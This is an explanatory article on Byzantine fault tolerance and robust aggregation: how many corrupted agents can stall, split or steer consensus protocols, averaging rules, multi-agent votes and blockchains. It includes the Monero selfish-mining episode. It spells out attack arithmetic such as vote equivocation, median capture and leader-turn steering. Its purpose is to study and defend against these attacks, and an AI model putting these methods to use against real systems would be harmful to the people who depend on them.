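# How many corrupted agents can steer a distributed learning or consensus system toward a chosen output

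## What it means for corrupted agents to steer a group

Many systems reach a result by combining contributions from separate participants. Servers agree on the order of entries in a shared record, computers train one machine learning model together, and groups of language model agents settle on a single answer. An adversary who controls some of the participants may want to stop such a system, make its results worse, or make it produce a particular result. Researchers in distributed computing, statistics, network science and machine learning have worked out how many the adversary must control for this last aim in various systems, and their answers range from one participant to two thirds of the group.

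One corrupted agent can be enough to steer a group that adopts the mean of its members' reports. Ten agents each measure the temperature of a room and report a number. Nine of them honestly report 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21 and 22 degrees, which add up to 180. An adversary controls the tenth agent and wants the group to adopt 50, so that agent reports 320, because (180 + 320)/10 = 50. For any other target y, it reports 10y − 180. The adversary needs to know the sum of the honest reports to hit the target exactly. If it guesses the sum, the mean misses the target by a tenth of the error in the guess.

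Suppose the group uses the median instead, which for ten reports is the average of the fifth and sixth in order. The result is 20 whether the tenth agent reports 320 or −320. Now suppose the adversary takes over three more agents, leaving honest reports of 18, 19, 20, 20, 21 and 22. If all four corrupted agents report very high numbers, the fifth and sixth reports are 21 and 22, and the median is 21.5. If they all report very low numbers, the median is 18.5. The adversary can get any result from 18.5 to 21.5, but none outside that range. A fifth corrupted agent removes this limit. The honest reports are now 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, so the adversary can control one of the two middle reports. For example, if all five corrupted agents report 78, the median is 50, the average of 22 and 78.

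### Honest, corrupted, Byzantine and committed agents

Let n be the total number of agents and f the number of corrupted agents, meaning those the adversary controls. The corrupted fraction is f/n. An honest agent follows the system's rules, though its contribution may still be mistaken. A threshold is the number or fraction of corrupted agents at which a stated kind of control becomes possible. Many papers instead give the largest number of corrupted agents that a system tolerates, which is one lower.

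A Byzantine agent is a corrupted agent that may send anything, including different messages to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a plan by messenger. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) reserves "malicious" for an agent that may behave arbitrarily but sends all its neighbours the same value. That restriction is natural where agents broadcast or observe one another through sensors.

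A committed agent keeps pushing one opinion and is immune to influence. The term comes from models of how opinions spread, such as the one in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011). In the naming game, a standard model of this kind, an ordinary agent gives up its opinion after hearing the same rival opinion in two interactions. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a committed agent as one that would keep its opinion even after infinitely many. Committed agents are weaker attackers than Byzantine ones because they tell everyone the same thing and do not adapt to what they hear. The agent that reported 320 falls between the two because it gave everyone the same number but chose that number after working out the honest sum.

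### Stall, split, shift and steer

Corrupted agents stall a system when they prevent it from reaching any result, and split it when they make honest agents reach different results. They shift the result when they change it somewhat, and steer it when they make it the one the adversary chose.

These aims can require very different numbers of corrupted agents, even within one system. Suppose the ten agents vote on plans. Each honest agent approves one plan and tells everyone, and an agent adopts a plan once it has counted enough approvals. The table shows how many corrupted agents each aim requires under two versions of this rule.

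| Aim | All ten must approve | Six of ten must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Stall a group whose honest agents all approve the same plan | 1 | 5 |
| Split honest agents who are evenly divided between two plans | impossible | 2 |
| Steer the group to a plan that no honest agent approves | impossible | 6 |

Two corrupted agents can split a group in which four honest agents approve plan A and four approve plan B. The corrupted agents tell A's supporters that they approve A, and B's supporters that they approve B. Every honest agent then counts six approvals for its own plan and adopts it.

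If the same two agents openly backed A, everyone would count six approvals for A and adopt it. The two agents would then have steered the group, though only to a plan that half the honest agents already wanted. Lamport and colleagues noted that a few traitors can affect a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost equally divided, and that neither decision could then be called bad. That is fair from the generals' point of view, but an adversary who preferred one plan would still count its adoption as a success.

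Raising the requirement from six approvals to ten makes splitting and steering impossible but stalling trivial. Real protocols face the same trade-off. In *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum*, Neu, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) define safety resilience as the largest corrupted fraction at which the records that users see stay consistent, and liveness resilience as the largest at which new transactions still get through. Someone confirming a large payment may accept a greater risk of an outage in return for a smaller risk of conflicting records.

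The number of corrupted agents a system can survive also depends on what the adversary wants. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) introduces "alive-but-corrupt" agents, which try to make the record inconsistent but do not try to halt the system if that fails. A protocol can withstand more of these than fully Byzantine agents. The assumption that corrupted agents won't try to halt the system is often plausible for steering, because an adversary who wants a particular result needs the system to finish.

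Shifting a system's output is easy to confuse with steering it toward a chosen one. Slides by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology list "availability breakdown", which disrupts access to a model, and "integrity violations", which cause incorrect output, among the categories of attack on machine learning. The second category covers both a general loss of accuracy and the exact wrong answer an attacker wanted. An experiment in which corrupted agents ruin a model's accuracy therefore does not show that they could have made it produce a chosen output.

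### Validity: which results are off limits

Definitions of consensus usually rule out stalling by requiring termination, meaning that every honest agent eventually decides, and splitting by requiring agreement, meaning that no two honest agents decide differently. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system could meet both requirements by always adopting the same predetermined value. So a third requirement, validity, ties the result to what honest agents proposed.

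Civit and colleagues treat a validity property as a function. Its input is the list of honest agents and their proposals, and its output is the set of results that the system may then adopt. For an adversary, everything outside that set is off limits, while anything inside it is a possible target. The common versions differ a good deal in how much they protect:

- Weak validity applies only when every agent is honest and all propose the same value, which must then be the result. A single corrupted agent makes the condition void, so weak validity alone prevents no steering at all.
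- Strong validity applies whenever all honest agents propose the same value, whatever the corrupted ones do. It would not protect the nine agents with thermometers, who disagree by a few degrees.
- Correct-proposal validity requires the result to be a value that some honest agent proposed. The adversary may still get to pick which one.

For numerical results, LeBlanc and colleagues use a range version, which requires the final value to lie between the lowest and highest starting values of the honest agents. In the temperature example, the median meets this condition even with four corrupted agents, whereas the mean fails it with one.

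The names vary between papers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) uses "strong validity" for the requirement that Civit and colleagues call correct-proposal validity, so a guarantee of strong validity may mean different things in different papers.

### Aggregation rules and their breakdown points

An aggregation rule is a function that combines the agents' contributions into one, such as a mean, a median or a majority vote. Its breakdown point is the fraction of corrupted agents at which the rule can no longer bound the damage. The idea comes from robust statistics, where bad data points take the place of corrupted agents. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, credit the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 dissertation and a simplified version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in 1983. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*,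 cites 1967 work by Hodges as a precursor of the finite-sample version.

The definition above uses the smallest fraction that breaks the rule, as Davies and Gather do. This gives 1/n for the mean and about one half for the median. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, instead uses the largest fraction that the rule survives. For ten agents, that gives 0 for the mean and 0.4 for the median.

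The MIT notes also prove that a large class of rules cannot limit the error when half the agents are corrupted. The class consists of rules, such as the mean and the median, whose result rises by a given amount when every agent adds that amount to its report. Suppose five reports are near 20 and five are near 1,020. Either group could be the honest one, and the rule would receive the same ten reports in both cases. To keep the error small, its result would have to be near 20 if the first group were honest and near 1,020 if the second were, but the same reports produce only one result. If an error of that size is acceptable, a gap larger than 1,000 leads to the same contradiction.

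Davies and Gather describe getting around this by building into the rule a range known in advance to contain the true value. No fraction of corrupted agents can then produce an unbounded error. But while a rule whose results always lie between 0 and 100 never breaks down in the formal sense, corrupted agents may still be able to choose any result in that range. Similarly, a corrupted majority dictates the outcome of a yes-or-no vote without any error becoming infinite.

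An adversary can also cause breakdown without being able to steer the group to every output. If the group adopts the highest report, one corrupted agent can push the result up without limit, so the breakdown point is 1/n. However, that agent cannot bring the result below the highest honest report. A breakdown point is useful evidence about steering, but it does not determine which targets the adversary can reach.

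### What must be fixed before a threshold means anything

Whether a system tolerates four corrupted agents out of ten depends on what those four can do. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) lists the modelling decisions other than the number of corrupted agents, and several of them matter for steering.

An adversary's power depends partly on what it sees before acting. In Abraham's "full information" model, the adversary sees the internal state of every agent and the content of every message. With private channels, it sees the contents only of messages to and from its own agents. A "rushing" adversary reads the honest messages that reach its agents in a round before choosing what those agents send in that round. The agent that reported 320 needed either this advantage or a good forecast of the honest messages.

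Another distinction is whether the adversary picks its agents in advance (a static adversary) or during the run (an adaptive one). This makes no difference in a system with no randomness, since the adversary can predict everything and plan for it. With randomness, it can decide the outcome. Suppose a thousand agents draw a random committee of ten to decide for all of them, and the adversary can corrupt ten agents. A static adversary would get an average of 0.1 agents onto the committee, while an adaptive one could wait for the draw and corrupt every member. Theorists still work with the harsher assumptions. For example, *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) assumes an adversary that is adaptive and rushing and has full information. Abraham's list also includes mobile adversaries, which can release one agent and take another, so over time they may control far more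 than f different agents.

The two-agent split in the voting example is possible only if corrupted agents can send different messages to different recipients. If every message reaches everyone in the same form, the honest agents count the same approvals and cannot end up with different plans.

When agents hear from only some of the others, the influence of corrupted agents depends on their position in the system's topology, the pattern of who communicates with whom. Two corrupted agents are a negligible fraction of a network of a thousand, but they may supply half of what an honest agent with four neighbours hears. Counting corrupted agents ignores these differences in position. In *Broadcast Basics*, Pagourtzis, Panagiotakos and Sakavalas contrast the usual threshold adversary, who can corrupt any set of agents up to a given size, with a general adversary, defined by a list of the sets it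 can corrupt.

Finally, someone has to limit how many identities one participant can have. If anyone can join the temperature group under any number of names, an outsider can register ten new agents, make up half of a group of twenty and control the median without corrupting any of the original ten. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, named this kind of forgery and argued that large systems cannot realistically prevent it without a central authority to certify identities. A system can ask each identity to solve a computational puzzle, but a participant with ten times the minimum resources can still pass as ten. If the system checks identities one after another, a single participant can reuse the same resources and pass as any number. Douceur calculated that if each corrupted participant can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction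 φ/g of bad participants, which is 3% when φ is 30% and g is 10.

These assumptions also interact. *Consensus under adversary majority*, a16z crypto's abstract of a talk by Joachim Neu, describes his work with four co-authors on four either-or assumptions, including whether participants can go offline and whether message delays have a known limit. They found the achievable safety and liveness resilience for each of the sixteen combinations.

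### Why some thresholds are fractions and others are counts

It takes five corrupted agents to control the median of ten reports and five hundred to control the median of a thousand, but one is enough to control the mean in both cases. A threshold is a fraction of the group when corrupted contributions have to outweigh or outnumber honest ones, because the number of corrupted agents needed then grows in proportion to the number of honest agents.

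Voting protocols produce fractions for a related reason, explained in Decentralized Thoughts' *The threshold adversary* (2019). Since f agents may never answer, a protocol can safely wait for at most n − f replies. Any two groups of n − f agents share at least n − 2f members, so they must overlap if f is less than n/2. Requiring the overlap to include an honest agent gives the familiar one-third limit. Both limits are fractions of n, so they grow with the size of the group.

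A threshold is an absolute count when one agent's power does not shrink as the group grows. For example, one corrupted agent can move the mean to any value if nothing limits the size of a report. If reports had to lie between 0 and 100, one agent among a thousand could move the mean by at most 0.1. The threshold can also be an absolute count because the rule contains a fixed constant. If a group discards the two highest and two lowest reports and averages the rest, three corrupted agents can control the result, whether the group has ten members or ten thousand.

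In a network, the relevant number may be local. LeBlanc and colleagues distinguish limits on the number of corrupted agents in the whole network, on their number among any honest agent's neighbours, and on their fraction of those neighbours. Open systems such as Bitcoin have no fixed number of participants, so the fraction refers to a share of a scarce resource, such as computing power or coins.

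Experiments often leave unclear whether the threshold is a proportion of the group or a fixed number of agents. If three corrupted agents steer a group of ten, the threshold might be 30% or three agents, and only a second experiment with a larger group can show which.

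## Agreement by exchanging messages: one third, one half and two thirds

The two corrupted agents split the voting group of ten by telling A's supporters one thing and B's supporters another. Honest agents can try to catch such lies by comparing the messages they received before they decide. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that withstanding one Byzantine agent takes at least four agents in total, and withstanding f of them takes at least 3f + 1. Until about 1980, computer scientists had generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty one. The bound applies to any kind of agent, including servers and language model agents playing the same game.

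### One traitor among three generals

Lamport and colleagues reduced the group decision to a task with a single sender. A commander sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

A group that can do this can also make joint decisions. Each agent takes a turn as commander and sends its own proposal to the rest. Every honest agent then holds the same list of n proposals, in which the honest agents' proposals are unaltered, and applies the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

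Now take a commander and two lieutenants who can only attack or retreat. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and claims he was ordered to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal. Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow his own order to retreat whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

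Lamport and colleagues warned readers to be very suspicious of reasoning this informal, and it does leave a gap. It covers a single exchange of reports, while a cleverer protocol might use many. A standard construction closes the gap. Take any protocol that supposedly works for three generals and run it honestly on six machines in a ring, in this order: a commander with the order "attack", Lieutenant 1, Lieutenant 2, a commander with the order "retreat", a second copy of Lieutenant 1, and a second copy of Lieutenant 2, who is next to the attacking commander. Every machine has one neighbour in each of the other two roles, just as the protocol expects. Three neighbouring pairs then give a contradiction:

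1. The attacking commander and the first Lieutenant 1 cannot tell the ring from a group of three in which a corrupted Lieutenant 2 imitates the other four machines. Lieutenant 1 must therefore attack.
2. The first Lieutenant 2 and the retreating commander cannot tell the ring from a group of three with a corrupted Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 2 must therefore retreat.
3. The first Lieutenant 1 and the first Lieutenant 2 cannot tell the ring from a group of three with a corrupted commander. They must therefore do the same thing.

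No protocol can satisfy all three requirements. Every run on the ring violates at least one of them, so even a protocol that makes random choices must fail in at least one of the three situations at least a third of the time.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a protocol let 3f agents withstand f corrupted ones. Three generals could use it by each simulating f of the agents. A single traitor would then control only f agents, so the generals could reach agreement despite the traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues showed that the group must have more than 3f members even for approximate agreement, where the lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of one another.

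With four generals and one traitor, a simple protocol works. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three orders received. If one lieutenant lies, the others still have two true reports and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants receive the same three orders and so make the same choice. Lamport and colleagues extended this to f traitors among 3f + 1 generals by adding more rounds of relayed reports. Their extension assumes that every general can message every other; sparser networks must meet further conditions.

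With fewer than four generals, some kind of failure is unavoidable, but the designer has some choice over which kind. Suppose each of two lieutenants attacks only if the commander and the other lieutenant both report an order to attack. A traitorous commander can't make loyal lieutenants act differently, because if he orders either one to retreat, both retreat. However, a traitorous lieutenant can steer the other toward retreat when a loyal commander has ordered an attack, though not toward attack when the commander has ordered a retreat.

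### What signatures change

The ring argument requires a corrupted agent to imitate the others. In the first pair, Lieutenant 2 has to report that the commander ordered a retreat when the commander never did. If commanders sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, Lieutenant 2 can't do this convincingly.

In the signed protocol of Lamport and colleagues, a lieutenant who receives a new order adds his own signature and sends it to everyone who has not yet signed it. At the end, each lieutenant applies the same rule to the set of orders he has collected. A commander who signs two different orders only reveals himself as a traitor, because both orders reach everyone. Traitors could still pass an order among themselves and show it to a single honest lieutenant at the last moment, so the protocol requires an order that arrives in the last round to carry f + 1 signatures. At least one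 of the signers is then honest and has already sent the order to everyone.

With signed messages, agreement is possible for any number of traitors, as long as messages arrive within a known time. Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong later found a version whose number of messages grows only with the square of the group's size. *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication* (Dolev, Fischer and colleagues, 1982) treats the harder case without signatures, where n must still exceed 3f.

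A reliable way to send one agent's proposal protects that proposal better than it protects the group's decision. In the usual method, described in *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017), all agents send their proposals this way, and everyone adopts the most frequent value on the shared list. If the honest members of a group of 100 all propose A, 49 corrupted agents can't change the result, but 51 can replace A with any value they choose. The honest agents will still agree with each other, since they all have the same list, but they will adopt the adversary's choice.

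No other rule would do better because, as with the temperature reports, no rule can identify which half of a group is honest. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) proves this with a case in which half the agents propose A and half propose B. The same messages would have to produce A if the agents proposing B are corrupted, and B if those proposing A are. Signatures therefore raise the limit for joint decisions from one third to one half.

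### Why one third returns when messages can be late

An agent that knows the longest time a message can take may treat a longer silence as a fault. Without a known limit, it can't tell whether a silent agent is corrupted or just slow. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies systems in which messages may be late for an unknown period before delays become bounded. Its algorithm with signatures again assumes at least 3f + 1 agents when up to f are corrupted.

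To see why, divide 99 agents into three groups of 33. The first group is honest and proposes A, the third is honest and proposes B, and the adversary controls the second. Messages between the two honest groups are slow. The corrupted agents tell the first group that they propose A and the third that they propose B. The first group now has 66 proposals for A and nothing from the other 33 agents. Those 33 could be corrupted agents that will never send anything. In that case, waiting for them would stall the system forever, and A would be the only acceptable result because every honest agent would have proposed it. So the first group adopts A. The third group adopts B for the same reason. Signatures don't prevent this, because the corrupted agents sign both sets of messages themselves and the honest groups can't compare them until after they have adopted different results.

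Civit and colleagues proved a more general version. When n ≤ 3f in this setting, a system can meet only trivial validity conditions, under which some value is acceptable no matter what the honest agents propose. Always adopting that value would deny both the adversary and the honest agents any influence over the output.

The one-third limit depends on the adversary controlling message delays. *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (2025) assumes random delays and shows that 2f + 1 agents with signatures are enough with high probability.

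### Counting to 67

Many protocols for slow networks adopt a proposal once about two thirds of the agents have voted for it. If 33 of 100 agents are corrupted and a proposal needs 67 votes, the 67 honest agents can pass it without them. The corrupted agents cannot get two conflicting proposals adopted, because each would need at least 34 honest votes, or 68 in total, and the 67 honest agents vote only once each. *Recursive Energy Efficient Agreement* (2026) uses the general rule that when f of n agents are corrupted, any n − f votes include at least n − 2f honest ones.

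One more corrupted agent removes both protections. If the 34 corrupted agents stay silent, the other 66 can't reach 67 votes, and the system stalls. If the honest agents are split 33 to 33 between two proposals, the corrupted agents can vote for both and give each exactly 67 votes. But to pass a proposal with no honest votes, the adversary needs 67 agents.

When a decision needs q votes out of n, and q is more than half of n, stalling takes n − q + 1 corrupted agents, splitting takes 2q − n, and dictating the outcome without honest votes takes q. With 80 votes needed out of 100, these are 21, 60 and 80. Stalling and splitting take about the same number of corrupted agents when q is two thirds of n.

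A corrupted group of 34 to 66 agents needs some honest votes to pass what it wants. It can often get them, because honest agents in most protocols don't vote based on whether they like a proposal.

### A corrupted leader's turn

In a typical protocol of this kind, one agent acts as leader and makes a proposal, the others vote, and another agent leads the next decision. Honest agents check only that the proposal follows the rules. In a payment system, for example, they check that each payment carries the payer's signature. A corrupted leader can therefore choose any result the rules permit during its turn, even if it is the only corrupted agent among a hundred. This can also happen in the generals problem. If a traitorous commander orders all his lieutenants to retreat, they all retreat, and both conditions hold.

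An adversary who wants a particular payment added to a shared record needs to lead only one turn. If leaders are drawn at random, a single corrupted agent among 100 would wait 100 turns on average to lead one. Keeping a payment out is harder, because any honest leader may include it.

With 34 corrupted agents, the adversary can combine its turns as leader with its power to stall. When an honest agent leads, the corrupted agents withhold their votes and the proposal fails with 66 votes. When a corrupted agent leads, the honest agents also approve its proposal, and it passes. The group therefore adopts only proposals that the adversary wrote, so a third of the agents can steer a long series of decisions even though they could never pass a proposal by themselves. This requires honest agents to keep approving whatever the rules permit, and it fails if the system replaces or penalises agents that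 don't vote.

### When the result must come from an honest agent

Most of the guarantees so far apply only when all honest agents propose the same value. If they disagree, a protocol may permit any result. In the signed algorithm of Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, an agent that has received 2f + 1 proposals, with no f + 1 of them alike, marks every value as acceptable. This preserves the guarantee because at least f + 1 of those proposals came from honest agents, and they would have matched if the honest agents had been unanimous. But it also makes values that only corrupted agents proposed acceptable.

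*Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) describes agreeing on a long value one binary digit at a time, and notes that honest agents may then adopt a value that none of them proposed. For instance, if three honest agents propose 110, 101 and 011, the majority in every position is 1, and the result is 111.

Strong consensus rules this out by requiring the result to be some honest agent's proposal, a condition Civit and colleagues call correct-proposal validity. Neiger (1993) showed in *Distributed Consensus Revisited* that the number of honest agents it requires depends on how many values are possible. With m possible values, n must exceed both 3f and mf.

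The second condition follows from counting proposals. If n is at most mf, the agents can be divided into m groups of at most f, each proposing a different value. Whichever value is chosen, the group that proposed it might be the corrupted one, and then no honest agent proposed that value. If n is greater than mf, some value must have more than f proposals, at least one of them from an honest agent. Adopting the most frequent value is then safe, provided everyone has the same list of proposals. Signatures and bounded delays can remove the 3f condition but not the mf condition, because the corrupted agents in this argument forge nothing and tell everyone the same thing.

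For 100 agents, strong consensus can withstand 33 corrupted agents when there are two or three possible values, 19 when there are five, and 9 when there are ten. With a hundred possible values, it can't withstand any. The limits are tighter on a slow network, because an agent can wait for only n − f proposals, and that number must exceed mf.

Disagreement among honest agents helps the adversary because they split their votes while the corrupted agents all vote for the same option. The table shows how many corrupted agents out of 100 are enough to win a plurality vote outright for an option that no honest agent supports, if the honest votes split as evenly as possible.

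| How the honest agents vote | Corrupted agents needed to win |
|---|---|
| All for one option | 51 |
| Divided between two options | 34 |
| Divided among four options | 21 |
| Divided among nine options | 11 |
| Each for a different option | 2 |

This weakness matters most when agents choose from a large range, such as all possible numbers or sentences. A designer can first narrow the range to a short list, but whoever draws up the list gains influence over the result.

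Before 2002, the only known protocol for strong consensus that withstood the maximum number of corrupted agents without relying on cryptography required exponential computation and communication. *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus* (Fitzi and Garay, 2002) introduced efficient protocols. Under strong consensus, however, the adversary may still steer the group to a proposal with only one honest supporter. To address this, Fitzi and Garay defined a stricter condition in *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003), under which no other value may have more than δ more honest supporters than the winner. If 40 honest agents propose A and 5 propose B, setting δ to 10 rules out B.

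### Stake in place of heads: Ethereum

Ethereum weights votes by stake so that a participant cannot gain votes by using many names. Participants called validators deposit coins, and each validator's vote counts in proportion to its deposit. When branches compete, validators build on the one with the most support in recent votes. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it.

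Ethereum validators with more than a third of the stake can prevent blocks from becoming final by withholding their votes. New blocks still join the chain, so payments continue with a weaker guarantee. If this goes on, Ethereum gradually reduces the deposits of the validators that aren't voting until those that are voting hold two thirds of the stake. An adversary with a third could also finalise two conflicting histories if the honest validators were evenly divided, for example by a network failure. To do so, it would have to sign contradictory votes, and if other participants can prove that a validator did this, Ethereum destroys some or all of its deposit.

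An adversary with more than half the stake controls which branch leads, and so can steer what goes into the record as long as honest validators keep following the ordinary rules. It can ignore any block containing a payment it wants to exclude and build on a rival block instead. Honest validators follow the branch with the most support, so they vote for the adversary's branch and help make it final. With two thirds of the stake, the adversary no longer needs their votes. Even then, it cannot spend other people's coins, because the software that users run rejects payments without the owner's signature.

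### Computing power in place of heads: the Monero episode

In Bitcoin and Monero, computing power takes the place of votes. Miners use it to solve puzzles, each solution lets its finder add a block, and everyone follows the chain that took the most work to produce. A miner with more than half the power can eventually produce a chain with more work in it than everyone else's. It can pay a merchant on the public chain while secretly building another chain without the payment, then publish the secret chain after the goods have arrived. Fortune (2018) reported an attack of this kind on Bitcoin Gold, a smaller currency derived from Bitcoin.

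A large minority of the power can also bring influence out of proportion to its size. In selfish mining, a miner keeps new blocks secret and publishes them when rivals have nearly caught up, so the rivals' work goes to waste. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, give the standard formula for the share of blocks that such a miner obtains:

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

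Here α is the miner's share of the computing power, and γ is the probability that an honest miner who finds the next block during a tie builds on the selfish miner's branch. If γ is 0, the formula gives a miner with one third of the power exactly one third of the blocks, so the tactic breaks even. With the same γ, a miner with 40% of the power would get about 48% of the blocks, and so would choose what goes into the record about 48% of the time.

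Qubic, a blockchain project that pays participants to direct their computers to outside tasks, tried this on Monero in 2025. It announced a successful takeover in a press release published in The Defiant as *Qubic Overtakes Monero's Hash Rate in Live "51% Takeover Demo"*. Outsiders had trouble checking the claim. Monero blocks don't identify their miners, and Qubic's founder had said it would stop reporting its Monero mining power after 2 August, according to The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy*.

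Several observers doubted that Qubic had a majority. The Defiant quoted the Monero developer Riccardo Spagni, who argued that a real majority miner would have kept going, collected the rewards and driven the other miners out. This assumes that Qubic wanted to maximise its mining income, though it may have cared more about publicity. Analysts at BitMEX Research also thought a majority unlikely, noting that the reorganization, in which one chain displaces another, had replaced only six blocks. Protos' *Qubic voids over 100 Monero transactions with longest ever 'reorg'* cited a later analysis that estimated Qubic's share was most likely between 28% and 35%.

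Lee and Kim's measurements are the best evidence. They identified Qubic's blocks by patterns in the data and checked these labels against records that Monero users had collected from Qubic's own network. Of the 13,000 blocks they initially attributed to Qubic, 12,989 appeared in those records. Qubic's share averaged 23.38% between August and mid-October. It exceeded 50% in some hours but never reached 51% over a day or a week. Hourly peaks are weak evidence of a majority because Monero produces only about 30 blocks an hour. A miner with 40% of the mining power would find more than half of them by luck in roughly one hour out of ten.

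The campaign also earned Qubic less than honest mining would have. Lee and Kim identified ten periods of likely selfish mining, in which Qubic had on average 28.33% of the power. Its blocks tended to reach other miners late, so γ was close to 0, and the formula then predicts a 24.56% share of the chain. Qubic got 25.75%, slightly more than predicted but less than its share of the power. Over these periods and the intervals that followed them, it got 4.0% fewer blocks than an honest miner with the same power would expect.

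Qubic could still rewrite recent history when it was lucky. On 14 September it replaced 18 blocks, about 70 minutes of the record. Judging by the timestamps, it had found 20 blocks in 66 minutes. A miner with 40% of the power would do this in only about one attempt in twenty, but Qubic could keep trying.

The new chain invalidated more than a hundred payments, but Qubic does not seem to have targeted them. Monero payments refer to earlier coins by their position in the record, and the replacement changed those positions. Monero makes users wait ten blocks before spending coins they have received, which normally prevents this problem, but the wait was too short for a reorganization of 18 blocks. By 26 September, no merchant had publicly reported losing money to a double payment.

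## Collective coin flipping: steering a random group decision with a small coalition

Protocols that choose their leaders at random need random numbers that no participant controls. If the agents generate those numbers themselves, this becomes another group decision that an adversary may try to steer. In 1985 Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial posed the simplest version of this problem, in which n agents together flip a coin, producing a bit that is 0 about half the time and 1 otherwise. Every agent picks a random value and broadcasts it, and a fixed rule turns the n values into one bit.

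Before the run begins, an adversary picks f agents to control, called the coalition. The honest agents broadcast first, and the coalition reads their values before choosing its own. The adversary has unlimited computing power, so the agents can't use cryptography to keep values secret until everyone has chosen. Unlike messages between Lamport's generals, every broadcast reaches everyone in the same form. The coalition therefore can't send different values to different agents, and the one-third limit doesn't apply. The only question is how well the coalition can steer the bit.

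The same mathematics describes a vote among undecided agents, if an outsider can predict their votes no better than coin tosses.

### Influence

An agent's influence is the probability that it can change the result after the other agents have drawn their values at random. Suppose three agents each broadcast a random bit and adopt the majority. One of them can change the result only if the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so each agent has an influence of 1/2.

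To study steering, it helps to measure a coalition's influence toward each result separately. *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* (Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai, 2014) defines influence toward 1 as the probability that the coalition can obtain a 1, minus the probability that the result would have been 1 anyway. One corrupted agent among the three can obtain a 1 unless both honest agents broadcast 0, which raises the probability of a 1 from 1/2 to 3/4. Its influence toward 1 is therefore 1/4. Its influence toward 0 is also 1/4, so its total influence is 1/2. Under other rules, the two influences can be very unequal.

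### Parity, majority and tribes

Under the parity rule, the result is 1 if an odd number of agents broadcast a 1. A single corrupted agent that broadcasts last can choose the result by counting the other agents' 1s and then sending whichever bit gives the parity it wants.

Majority voting is harder to steer. If 10,000 honest agents vote at random, the number of 1s averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If 200 corrupted agents all vote 1, they win unless the honest agents cast 4,900 or fewer 1s, so they win about 98% of the time. With a million honest voters the standard deviation is 500, and 2,000 corrupted agents have the same chance. The number of corrupted agents needed grows with the square root of the group's size, so the share needed falls from 2% to 0.2%. The coalition doesn't have to vote last, because its members vote 1 however the others vote, so committed agents would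 have the same effect.

Ben-Or and Linial improved on this by grouping the agents in threes, taking the majority in each group, grouping those results in threes, and so on. To dictate the result, an adversary needs two of the three branches at every level. With nine levels, this takes 2⁹ = 512 of the 3⁹ = 19,683 agents, and in general it takes about n^0.63 of n agents. Smaller coalitions have limited influence, at most proportional to their size divided by n^0.63 (Ivanov and Viola, *Resilient functions*, 2024).

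Another of their rules, called tribes, divides the agents into small groups, or tribes, and outputs 1 if at least one tribe votes 1 unanimously. For the two results to be equally likely, each tribe must have slightly fewer than log₂ n members. With 710 tribes of ten, for example, each tribe has a 1 in 1,024 chance of voting 1 unanimously, and the result is 1 about half the time.

An adversary can force a 1 with ten of these 7,100 agents if they make up a whole tribe, but making a 0 almost certain takes an agent voting 0 in nearly every tribe. With 355 agents in different tribes, the chance of a 0 rises from 50% to 71%, and with 690 it reaches 98%. In general, Bourgain and colleagues note that about log n agents have a large influence toward 1, while a large influence toward 0 takes a multiple of n/log n.

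Individual influence is a poor guide to what a coalition can do. In a majority vote among 7,100 agents, each agent has an influence of about 0.9%. Under the tribes function, each has an influence of only about 0.1%, yet ten of them can force the output to be 1.

### The limit for one-bit messages

No rule with one-bit messages can withstand the corruption of a fixed share of the group, such as 10%, once the group is large enough. This follows from a 1988 theorem by Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial. They proved that under any balanced rule (one whose two results are about equally likely), some agent has an influence of at least a constant times (log n)/n. Simpler arguments guarantee only about 1/n.

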